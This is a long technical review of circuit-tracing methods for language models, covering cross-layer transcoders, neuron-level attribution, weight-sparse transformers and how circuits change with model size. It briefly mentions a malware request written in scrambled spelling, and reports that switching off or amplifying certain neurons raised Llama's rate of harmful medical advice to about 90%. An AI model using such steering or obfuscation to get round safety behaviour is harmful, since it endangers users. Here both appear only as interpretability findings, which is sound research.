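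### Testing a graph by intervention

A graph describes the corrected replacement model, so conclusions drawn from it about the original model are hypotheses. Ameisen and colleagues test them by changing a group of features in the original model and checking whether other features and the output respond as predicted.

For the sum 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the last-digit path weakened, the path for size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 would fit adding 9 to 9, but when they suppressed the features for 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 to 6 would suggest. The test supports two separate paths much better than it supports an exact account of the arithmetic.

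These interventions are also a less demanding test than they sound. The researchers often have to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, because setting them to zero changes too little. They usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. They also freeze the attention patterns, and they acknowledge that the method nearly guarantees that direct connections will pass the test. If a graph shows feature A activating B and B activating C, suppressing A will almost always weaken B, so the effect on C is the real test.

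Broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first. Making the same change to the original model and the corrected replacement had similar effects one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Short paths through a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long ones.

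### What the graphs leave out

Frozen attention patterns are the most serious limitation. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the first "Aunt". The graph shows that "Sally" appeared earlier in the text, but not why the model attended to it. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose B because B was the marked answer, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found that this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

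Error nodes can also hide the steps behind a model's response. When researchers gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Graphs also omit inactive features, even though a model may answer a question because something switched off a feature that would have made it decline.

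The features can be too narrow. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all 12. Larger CLTs had even more specific features. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by several laboratories, describes a related problem with addition. Other research suggests that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but transcoder graphs show lookup tables for particular combinations of digits.

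### What it costs to train and store a CLT

Ameisen and colleagues estimate training costs for two of Google's open models, assuming that each H100 GPU works at half its maximum speed, or about 500 trillion operations per second. The table adds a run that Draye and colleagues carried out, and the time needed to count activations on 20 million tokens at the same speed:

| Model | Features | Training text | Training the CLT | Counting activations |
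|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 million | 300 million tokens | 136 GPU-hours (measured) | about 1.6 minutes |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion tokens | 210 GPU-hours (estimated) | about 3.5 minutes |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion tokens | 3,844 GPU-hours (estimated) | about 12 minutes |

Training a CLT takes thousands of times as long as counting, and almost 20,000 times as long for the 9-billion-parameter model. These estimates may be too low. The Llama CLT has 20.4 billion parameters: 136 blocks of 65,536 × 2,048 output weights, plus 2.1 billion input weights. At six operations per parameter per token and the speed assumed for the Gemma models, training it should have taken about 20 GPU-hours, but it took nearly seven times as long. Reading activations from disk and passing results between GPUs also take time, and groups with less engineering support than Anthropic should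 expect these steps to slow their training.

This CLT has about 17 times as many parameters as the model it imitates. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 41 gigabytes of memory. The usual training algorithm also stores two four-byte numbers for every parameter, which brings the total to about 200 gigabytes, more than two H100s can hold. For Gemma 2 9B, the estimated number of operations implies a CLT with about 380 billion parameters.

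The training data can take up even more space. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the activations of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens take up over 130 terabytes. Draye and colleagues compressed their activations from about 20 terabytes to 4, with some loss of precision. Researchers can also avoid storing activations by computing them as needed, but they then have to recompute them if they reuse the same text. In comparison, storing one count for each neuron in the 66-billion-parameter OPT model takes 9.4 megabytes.

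Using a separate transcoder for each layer takes far fewer output weights than using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with the same number of features. But the Anthropic researchers found that CLTs did as well or better for the same training compute, because they needed fewer features.

### What it costs to make and read a graph

Making a graph takes one backward pass for each active feature the researcher wants to explain. The software package *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes at most 7,500 features by default. For Gemma 2 2B and a 20-token prompt, that many backward passes take at most about 1.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations, or three seconds on an H100 at the speed assumed above. Moving the transcoder's weights in and out of memory will add to this time. Once the transcoder exists, one graph needs less than 2% of the computation of an activation count over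 20 million tokens. The graph also covers much less than the count, because it explains only the model's prediction at one position.

A person has to read the graph, and even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. If a researcher needs a minute to look at each feature's top passages and label it, labeling 200 nodes takes more than three hours, not counting any grouping or interventions. Pruning more saves time but loses detail. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues could reduce the graph from 236 nodes to 55, but this lowered its completeness from 0.87 to 0.70.

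Labels are also easy to get wrong. In the addition study, the researchers at first mislabeled a feature for "6 plus 9" as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They could correct the label because they could test the feature on every two-digit addition, but nobody can test a feature about, say, harmful requests on every relevant input.

### Who pays for the transcoder?

Most users no longer have to train their own transcoders, because *circuit-tracer* works with published ones for Gemma, Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS models. According to its documentation, Gemma 2 2B runs on the free GPUs in Google Colab, which have 15 gigabytes of memory. Users can also make graphs on the website Neuronpedia without supplying any hardware, and they had made over 7,000 by the time of Lindsey and colleagues' report. If a single CLT that took 210 GPU-hours to train had been used for all of them, the training would have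 taken less than two GPU-minutes per graph.

Whoever trains the transcoders now bears the cost and chooses which models to cover. The published CLTs cover only a few models, including Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 20B. For Gemma 3 and Qwen3, the package provides one transcoder per layer. Someone who wants to trace circuits in a new or further-trained model may have to pay to train a new transcoder or check that an old one still fits, whereas counting activations requires only the model.

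### Can a CLT turn several steps into one?

A CLT can reproduce a model's outputs while misrepresenting how the model computes them. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a small network that computes a logical formula in known steps. The CLT replaced the multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations.

The usual sparsity penalty helps to explain why. Ameisen and colleagues use

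$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert W_i \rVert\, a_i\big)$$

where $a_i$ is a feature's activation, $\lVert W_i \rVert$ is the length of all its output weights joined into one vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. Suppose that a model computes B from A in one layer, and C from B in the next. A faithful CLT uses one feature to read A and write B, and another to read B and write C. If both have an activation of 1 and output weights of length 1, and the penalty is small enough for tanh to be nearly a straight line, they cost 2 units. A single feature that reads A and writes both B and C has output weights of length √2, so it costs only 1.41. The shortcut is cheaper, and training will favour it whenever it predicts the layers' outputs equally well.

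The resulting graph shows A leading directly to C. This looks correct on the training text, but anyone who used the graph to predict the effect of suppressing B would be wrong, because C would disappear in the real model. Penalising each block of output weights separately would give the two solutions equal penalties in this example, but the CLT's training still wouldn't favour the faithful one.

It is less clear how often this happens in language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. The 2026 paper reports preliminary evidence that CLTs and per-layer transcoders sometimes lead to sharply different explanations of the same behaviour, but the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. The Anthropic researchers had already warned that a CLT's structure differs from the model's. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other,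 and the CLT graph did not. But per-layer transcoders were about as faithful as CLTs overall when the researchers compared the effects of interventions, so switching to them isn't a complete solution. Making both graphs and testing the steps where they differ would be safer.

Lindsey and colleagues describe a graph of Gemma 2 2B completing the two-step prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The graph has a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as well as shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin. The model could well have learned both, but the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could also introduce a shortcut that the model doesn't use. Suppressing the Texas features in the original model would show how much the answer depends on the intermediate step.

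### Do circuits carry over to other versions of a task?

Rai and colleagues tested a different assumption, that a model handles all examples of a task in the same way. They worked with circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers, not CLT features, in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They wrote several versions of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject but not the task itself. Then they found a circuit for each version and measured its faithfulness on the others:

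| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming who received an object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Naming which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In one case, a circuit in Qwen2.5 for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Someone who tested it only on the first object would have found it faithful but misunderstood how the model does the task.

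The totals make the problem look somewhat more uniform than it is, because the box task supplies 101 of the 136 pairs and all the sequence circuits transferred. The researchers also counted a transfer as failed if the loss of faithfulness was larger than chance variation, so some failures may be small. When only one circuit transfers, the model may be using one mechanism for the simpler version and adding to it for the other. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

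A high faithfulness score doesn't rule out such a mixture. When Rai and colleagues combined addition and box questions in one dataset, the circuit they found for Llama scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Most of the combined circuit's connections came from one or the other of these single-task circuits, so the method had merged the two. They propose first sorting examples by their attribution scores and then finding a circuit for each group, though they treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

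An attribution graph covers only one prompt, so it can't mix examples in this way, but it also can't show whether the model would do the same on the next prompt. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to a record of a program's execution. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not how it adds in general. To make a general claim about addition, a researcher has to compare graphs for many sums, and each graph adds to the reading time.

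## Can circuits be traced through neurons without training a second model?

Most of the computation in circuit tracing goes into training a transcoder. Arora and colleagues tested whether researchers can skip this step. On a grammar task in Llama 3.1 8B, they found that circuits of ordinary neurons were about as small and as faithful as circuits of sparse autoencoder features. Tracing a short prompt this way takes seconds of GPU time, but researchers still have to work out what the neurons do.

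### Why activations and not outputs?

Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as "neurons", but each coordinate is a weighted combination of the activations of the layer's actual neurons. Suppose that only one neuron matters for a task, with an activation of 2 and output weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.4, 0.2). It adds (1, −0.6, 0.8, 0.4) to the residual stream. Capturing this takes four units in a circuit of output coordinates but only one in a circuit of activations.

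In both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, circuits built from MLP output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons to work equally well, even though there are fewer coordinates to choose from. Each MLP layer in Llama has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates. The neurons' scores had more extreme values, so fewer neurons added up to the same effect. The highest-scoring neurons were also spread more evenly through the model than the highest-scoring output coordinates, which were concentrated in the last two layers.

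### Scoring every neuron with one backward pass

Arora and colleagues first scored the neurons with integrated gradients, using ten backward passes. They then switched to RelP, which needs only one. Like CLT graphs, RelP holds the attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values on the text in question. It also fixes σ(z), the factor by which SiLU multiplies a gate total z.

A neuron's score is then

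$$(v - v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $v$ is its activation on one sentence, $v'$ its activation on a contrasting sentence, and $m$ the result to explain, computed with those constants.

Suppose a gate total is −1, so SiLU gives −0.269. An ordinary gradient estimates the effect of this total, compared with a total of zero, by multiplying −1 by the slope at that point, 0.072, which gives −0.072. RelP multiplies −1 by the constant σ(−1), which is 0.269, and gives the correct −0.269. RelP's estimate is approximate when the comparison is with a total other than zero. If the total on the contrasting sentence is 1, the true change in SiLU's output is −1, but RelP gives −0.54.

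Gated layers need one more correction because they multiply two totals. A gate total of 2 and an up total of 3 give an activation of 5.28. With σ held constant, multiplying each total by its gradient gives 5.28 for each, so the two contributions sum to twice the activation. RelP halves both so that they sum to 5.28.

These constants only affect the ranking of neurons, because the researchers test the resulting circuits on the original model. A neuron graph also has no error nodes, since its units are part of the model. But it cannot explain why the model attended to a particular word, which is also the main weakness of CLT graphs.

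RelP's advantage may be limited to small units. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests circuits of whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP's average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.08, the same as for a method using ordinary gradients. The paper's claim that RelP performs best on this benchmark is therefore too strong.

### Making verbs agree with their subjects

The grammar task uses four sentence patterns, each with a singular and a plural version:

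| Sentence | Verb | Contrasting sentence | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents | are | The parent | is |
| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each pattern, Arora and colleagues scored the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the highest-scoring ones on 40 other pairs. They measured the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the other form.

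With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness when ablated neurons were set to their averages. The researchers count a neuron at two positions as two units. A sentence with six positions has about 2.75 million units, so the circuit contains about 1 in 14,000 of them. The attention layers kept working throughout, so the circuit is not the whole mechanism.

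With integrated gradients, neuron circuits had to be somewhat larger than autoencoder circuits, but RelP eliminated that difference. Neurons also did well when the researchers scored them by measuring each activation against zero instead of using contrasting sentences. This matters in practice because most text has no natural contrasting sentence.

The results are good evidence that autoencoders are unnecessary for finding a small circuit on this task. The test did not include transcoders, so it doesn't show that neurons are as good as them. Ameisen and colleagues found cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) clearly better than neurons, but they had set the neurons' smaller activations to zero. Researchers could settle the question by tracing the same prompts in one model twice, once with its neurons and once with a CLT.

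### How many connections does the circuit need?

To study connections, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, which have up to about 500,000 possible edges between them. Their best method preserved over 80% of the behaviour with about 100,000 edges. The paper describes this as 10% of the candidates, but 100,000 is 20% of 500,000, and 10% would be 50,000. Either way, the circuit has 50 to 100 edges per starting neuron, so even a circuit with few neurons can have far too many connections for a person to follow.

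The best method counted only direct effects. If neuron A affects C both directly and through B, the edge from A to C excludes the effect through B, which the edges from A to B and from B to C already represent. Including it there gave worse circuits.

### From Dallas to Austin

The researchers then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, they traced the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of the total. This left 257 neurons. From these, they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups by hand:

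| Group | Neurons | Layers (counting from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

Multiplying a group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 could change the model's top answer for every group except "State". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model output the capital of another state, as we would expect if it first identifies Dallas as being in Texas and then retrieves the state's capital.

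This supports the two-step explanation, but the choice of neurons weakens the evidence. Anthropic researchers had already found the same kinds of groups in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a CLT, so Arora and colleagues knew what to look for when they picked 23 of 257 neurons. The neurons also fit their group names only loosely. According to the descriptions, one "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas.

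A test of a single neuron is more convincing. For each of the 50 questions, the researchers varied the activation of one "Say a capital" neuron in layer 23 between zero and twice its normal value. For most questions, this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", presumably when the activation was low. Huang and colleagues had found no task where swapping one neuron changed the answer, but they studied an older model and did not choose neurons by their estimated contribution to the output.

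### Neurons excluded by hand and misleading descriptions

Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand, because these were always active and appeared in every dataset. Measuring activations against zero makes such neurons look important. For example, a neuron whose activation is always 5 and whose gradient is 0.4 scores 2 when measured against zero, but 0 when two sentences are compared, because its activation doesn't change. Leaving these neurons out is reasonable when studying what distinguishes one prompt from another, but it doesn't show that the model would work without them.

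The automatic descriptions are a bigger problem, because the researchers relied on them to choose the 23 neurons. Their experiment with addition shows how much a description can miss. They traced all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one for every digit. One neuron's contribution was higher for a sum ending in 1 than for a sum ending in another digit in 99.9% of comparisons. Yet its description is about the word "and" before lists. The description of a neuron for sums ending in 7 mentions years and US presidents.

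The remainder after dividing the answer by 3, 7 or 9 should be of little use for adding numbers in base 10, so a search for neurons that track it served as a check. The best neurons tracked it only slightly better than chance. The neurons found for last digits are therefore unlikely to be an accident of searching through so many candidates.

### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

Even 257 neurons are too many to examine by hand for one question. In *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the same researchers automated the work of grouping and describing them. For each neuron, their program calculates how much every earlier token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects.

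The program combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. Negative similarities count as zero, so the program usually separates a neuron that promotes "Austin" from one that suppresses it, even if both respond to "Dallas".

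Arora and colleagues divided the neurons for the state-capital questions into 64 groups, a number they chose themselves, and set each group to zero in turn. These are some of the results for the Dallas question:

| Group set to zero | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
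| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin 98.4% |

These results are stronger evidence for the two steps than the original experiment, because nobody picked the neurons to fit an expected explanation. However, most groups had little effect. Of the 25 tested on this question, 22 left the probability of "Austin" at 94% or more.

Language models write and score descriptions of the groups, much as GPT-4 did for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and the program keeps the best of up to 20 attempts. On eight groups that people had put together, these descriptions scored about the same as an expert's for inputs (0.77 versus 0.78) and higher for outputs (0.81 versus 0.65). The comparison favours the language models because they had up to 20 attempts and a language model did the scoring.

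In a second experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers to one prompt. When the researchers switched off 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect", the rate rose to 88%. When they instead doubled the activations of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, it rose to 90%. Both changes also made more answers incoherent, but the neurons clearly influence whether the model gives this advice.

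The labels were less reliable. For example, switching off another group reduced harmful answers to zero, but the paper labels this group "urgent medication reminders" in one place and "medical pronouns" in another. The researchers suspect that the group helps the model follow instructions in general.

Tracing all 10,000 sums took about six hours on four H100 GPUs, or 9 GPU-seconds per sum. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT on Gemma 2 9B, a model of similar size, would take 3,844 GPU-hours, enough to trace about 1.6 million such circuits. Tracing needs no second model, but the automatic descriptions do, because they come from Claude models and specially trained versions of Llama.

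### Training a model to have small circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained new models whose neurons have few connections. After every training update, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream.

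They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could perform it with all other units held at their average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

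Gao and colleagues understood a circuit for nested lists well enough to predict the model's mistakes. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, and it estimates the depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 in 10 tokens but only 0.05 in 40, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

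Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers also had difficulty keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think the method is unlikely to ever produce a leading model.

It also explains the new model rather than one that people already use. To connect the two, the researchers trained a sparse model together with an ordinary one and "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed one unit in the sparse model and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other quotation mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

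### Can a pruned circuit misrepresent the model?

A search for the smallest circuit that does a task may find one that the full model doesn't use. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program tried to replicate the OpenAI results in small two-layer models trained on children's stories. Sparse weights again usually led to smaller circuits. But the same kind of search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing openings like "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for predicting "he" or "she".

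Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". During the search, the two people always had different genders, so a model could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right about 81% of the time, so it must mostly have matched the first person. Many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong, because they had used the opposite of the second person's gender. Some units also responded to different things in the pruned circuit than in the full model.

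This is strong evidence against relying on size and accuracy alone, but it isn't a direct test of the OpenAI circuits, because the replication used different tasks and set the removed units to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. The researcher acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues also showed that removing their circuits severely harms task performance, although they agree that tests with averages cannot fully establish faithfulness.

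A commenter on the post suspects that recent neuron circuits have a similar problem, but has not checked. In a large network, researchers can often find units whose removal causes errors that cancel out, so the network gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The circuits for verb agreement are probably less vulnerable, because Arora and colleagues rank neurons by estimated contribution instead of searching for the best-performing combination. The post's researcher expects attribution graphs to be more faithful for the same reason. But the 40 test pairs for verb agreement follow the same sentence patterns as the other 300, so they would not reveal whether the circuit works only for those patterns. Tracing a nonsense task through neurons and testing the agreement circuit on new kinds of sentences would be useful checks.

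### What a circuit shows that an activation count cannot

An activation count can show that a neuron is active when a model answers a question about state capitals, but not that changing the neuron makes the model answer "Texas" instead of "Austin". Circuits can also reveal functions that are hard to see in ordinary text. For example, a neuron that seems to be about the word "and" also contributes to sums ending in 1.

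Counting by token or short phrase also works poorly when distant text activates a neuron. Arora and colleagues examined 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found that the eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. A binary count would miss how the bracket circuit works, because the size of its depth signal matters, not just whether the signal is active.

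The neurons in a small circuit can still be hard to interpret, because other tasks may use them too. In the agreement circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neuron is positive on the English word "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Another neuron in that circuit, according to its automatic descriptions, is positive on text about chemical production and negative on French words such as "pourrait". Test sentences about secretaries and cars would not reveal either response.

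Gao and colleagues found that even in weight-sparse models, some units in their circuits respond to several unrelated things in the wider training data. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) describes a more demanding test of whether people can understand individual weights across all of the training text, not just on one task.

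## Do cheap statistics and circuit studies agree about what changes with model size?

Arora and colleagues traced neuron circuits for verb agreement in only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, so their results don't show whether a larger model would need more or fewer neurons. The circuit studies that compare model sizes treat each attention head and each whole MLP layer as one unit, while activation statistics describe single neurons. Because the two approaches rarely measure the same thing, most of their findings about size are compatible, but few confirm each other.

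### The same steps in different attention heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published 154 snapshots of each model, taken over 300 billion tokens of training. At each snapshot, the researchers estimated the importance of every connection with integrated gradients, then looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They used four tasks:

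- completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary"
- choosing "he" or "she" for a person named earlier
- completing the year in which a war ended with one later than the year it began
- making a verb agree with its subject.

Above a minimum size that depended on the task, larger models did not learn faster. The attention heads that perform each task also appeared after similar amounts of training text in models of different sizes.

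Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160m, one head began copying the correct name after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance on the task stayed steady.

The researchers then checked whether the model still solved the John and Mary task in the same way. They had found three steps in the trained model: some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group raises the score of "Mary" or lowers that of "John". For each step, they compared the effect of ablating these heads with the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced the same point in the circuit. The heads for the last step accounted for over 70% of the effect, and those for the other steps generally for over 50%. These percentages changed little during training and were also high in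 larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters.

This is good evidence that the same steps persist, but the researchers tested for steps they already knew about, so they could have missed steps that only larger models use. They also ran the test on only one task, which depends heavily on attention heads. Two of their other tasks, pronouns and verb agreement, depend mostly on MLP layers, but they didn't examine how the computation is divided among the neurons in those layers.

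Larger models also tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of heads and MLP layers in its circuit was 0.9 for the years task, 0.72 for both the names and verb agreement tasks, and 0.6 for the pronouns task. With only six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so only the years result is significant. The averages also include early snapshots, when the models could not yet do the tasks and their circuits meant little.

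### More connections but a smaller share

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied five Pythia models with a task that requires almost no knowledge of language. The model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten other words and the first five words again, then has to repeat the target. The researchers drew the words from four groups, from rare to common in Pythia's training data, plus a control sample that followed the natural mix of frequencies. They found circuits with ACDC, which removes a connection if doing so changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold. They used three samples of sentences for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits.

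Depending on the frequency of the words, the circuits kept 29–32% of all connections in Pythia-70m and only 2.5–3.2% in Pythia-1.4b. The circuits from the control sample that the researchers used to choose their thresholds show why this does not mean that circuits shrink:

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Possible connections | In the circuit | Share | In the circuit at one common threshold |
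|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70m | 6 × 8 | 1,324 | 436 | 32.9% | 590 |
| 160m | 12 × 12 | 11,467 | 1,396 | 12.2% | 1,396 |
| 410m | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 3,444 | 4.3% | 2,073 |
| 1b | 16 × 8 | 10,009 | 939 | 9.4% | 1,425 |
| 1.4b | 24 × 16 | 80,581 | 2,097 | 2.6% | 2,097 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the number of possible connections grows 61-fold, while the number in the circuit grows 4.8-fold. The circuit gains 1,661 connections, but its share of the possible connections falls from about a third to a fortieth. This fall is almost inevitable because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of heads and layers, so a circuit would have to become extremely dense to keep the same share.

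The last column matters because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each model, and a stricter threshold keeps fewer connections. At the chosen thresholds, the 1.4b model's circuit seems much smaller than the 410m model's. At a common threshold of about 0.0006, used in a robustness check, the two are almost the same size. These models have the same number of layers and heads, although the 1.4b model has more than three times as many parameters. The 1b model has fewer heads than the 410m model and a smaller circuit. On this task, then, the number of connections in a model's circuit depends more on its number of heads and layers than on its number of parameters.

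The two studies are consistent on size, because Tigges and colleagues counted components, whereas the falling percentage is of connections. The number of components also rises in the copying task, from about 41 of Pythia-70m's 48 heads (85%) to about 170 of Pythia-1.4b's 384 (44%). Bayat Makou and colleagues also studied verb agreement, where the average circuit grew from 30 connections in the 70m model to 386 in the 1.4b model. But their threshold was about 16 times higher for the smallest model than for the largest, and a higher threshold removes more connections, so the comparison exaggerates the growth. The three models in between shared a threshold and had 99, 133 and 151 connections, in order of size.

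It might seem harder to reconcile what the studies report about stability.

Tigges and colleagues found that larger models' circuits kept more of the same components from one training snapshot to the next. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their circuit search on new sentences with words of the same frequency. In Pythia-70m, 68–73% of connections appeared in all three searches, compared with only 21–27% in the larger Pythia-1.4b. Both findings can be true because the same components can exchange information by many routes, and a deeper model has more routes.

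### Do differently shaped circuits do the same job?

The circuits for rare and common words also differed slightly more from each other than repeated searches on the same group did. To find out whether the difference mattered, the researchers began with the connections that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the connections found for only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others:

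$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average rise on the other conditions}}{\text{rise on the condition itself}}$$

The added connections do not seem to do anything special for rare words, because they did not help much less with common ones. In Pythia-1.4b, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own condition and 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97%. The same number of random connections raised it by only 0.01. Across the five models, the efficiency was 81–97%.

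A test like this is useful only if it can also detect a real difference, so the researchers trained small models to either copy a word from the prompt or recall an answer memorised in training, depending on the first token. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for copying and recall, and in those models the transfer efficiency was about −0.06.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is strong, but whole circuits were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on more common words, while circuits for common words scored only 72% on rarer words. The researchers attribute this difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. On verb agreement, the asymmetry was reversed in four of the five models.

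If two circuits in one model can differ in shape and do the same job, extra connections in a larger model are weak evidence that it uses a more complicated method. The extra connections may only be other ways of doing the same job.

In the same study, 62–68% of neurons in each of the five models had different average inputs for words of different frequencies, with no clear trend by size. The circuit tests suggest that rare and common words mostly share one mechanism, though someone who had only this simple statistic might have expected them to need separate ones.

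### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one

If models of different sizes work alike, a circuit found in a small model should help locate its counterpart in a larger one. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested this with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models on six tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. They scored each attention head and MLP layer in the small model, then trained a table of weights to convert these into scores for the large model's components. During training, they ran the large model on an altered prompt and restored each component's original activation in proportion to its predicted score. They adjusted the table's weights to recover the original output with as few components as possible.

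The table below shows the average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes on one multiple-choice task. The last column, calculated here, gives the share of the gap between an untrained conversion and a direct search that the prediction closes:

| Small to large model | Untrained conversion | Predicted circuit | Direct search | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
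| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

Shao and colleagues report higher recovery, such as 50% for Llama 1B to 8B, because they divide the predicted score by the direct score without subtracting what an untrained conversion achieves. Their best result also uses a weak baseline, since the direct search did poorly in the 3B model. The predicted scores are the best of several training arrangements, and the test has only 50 questions.

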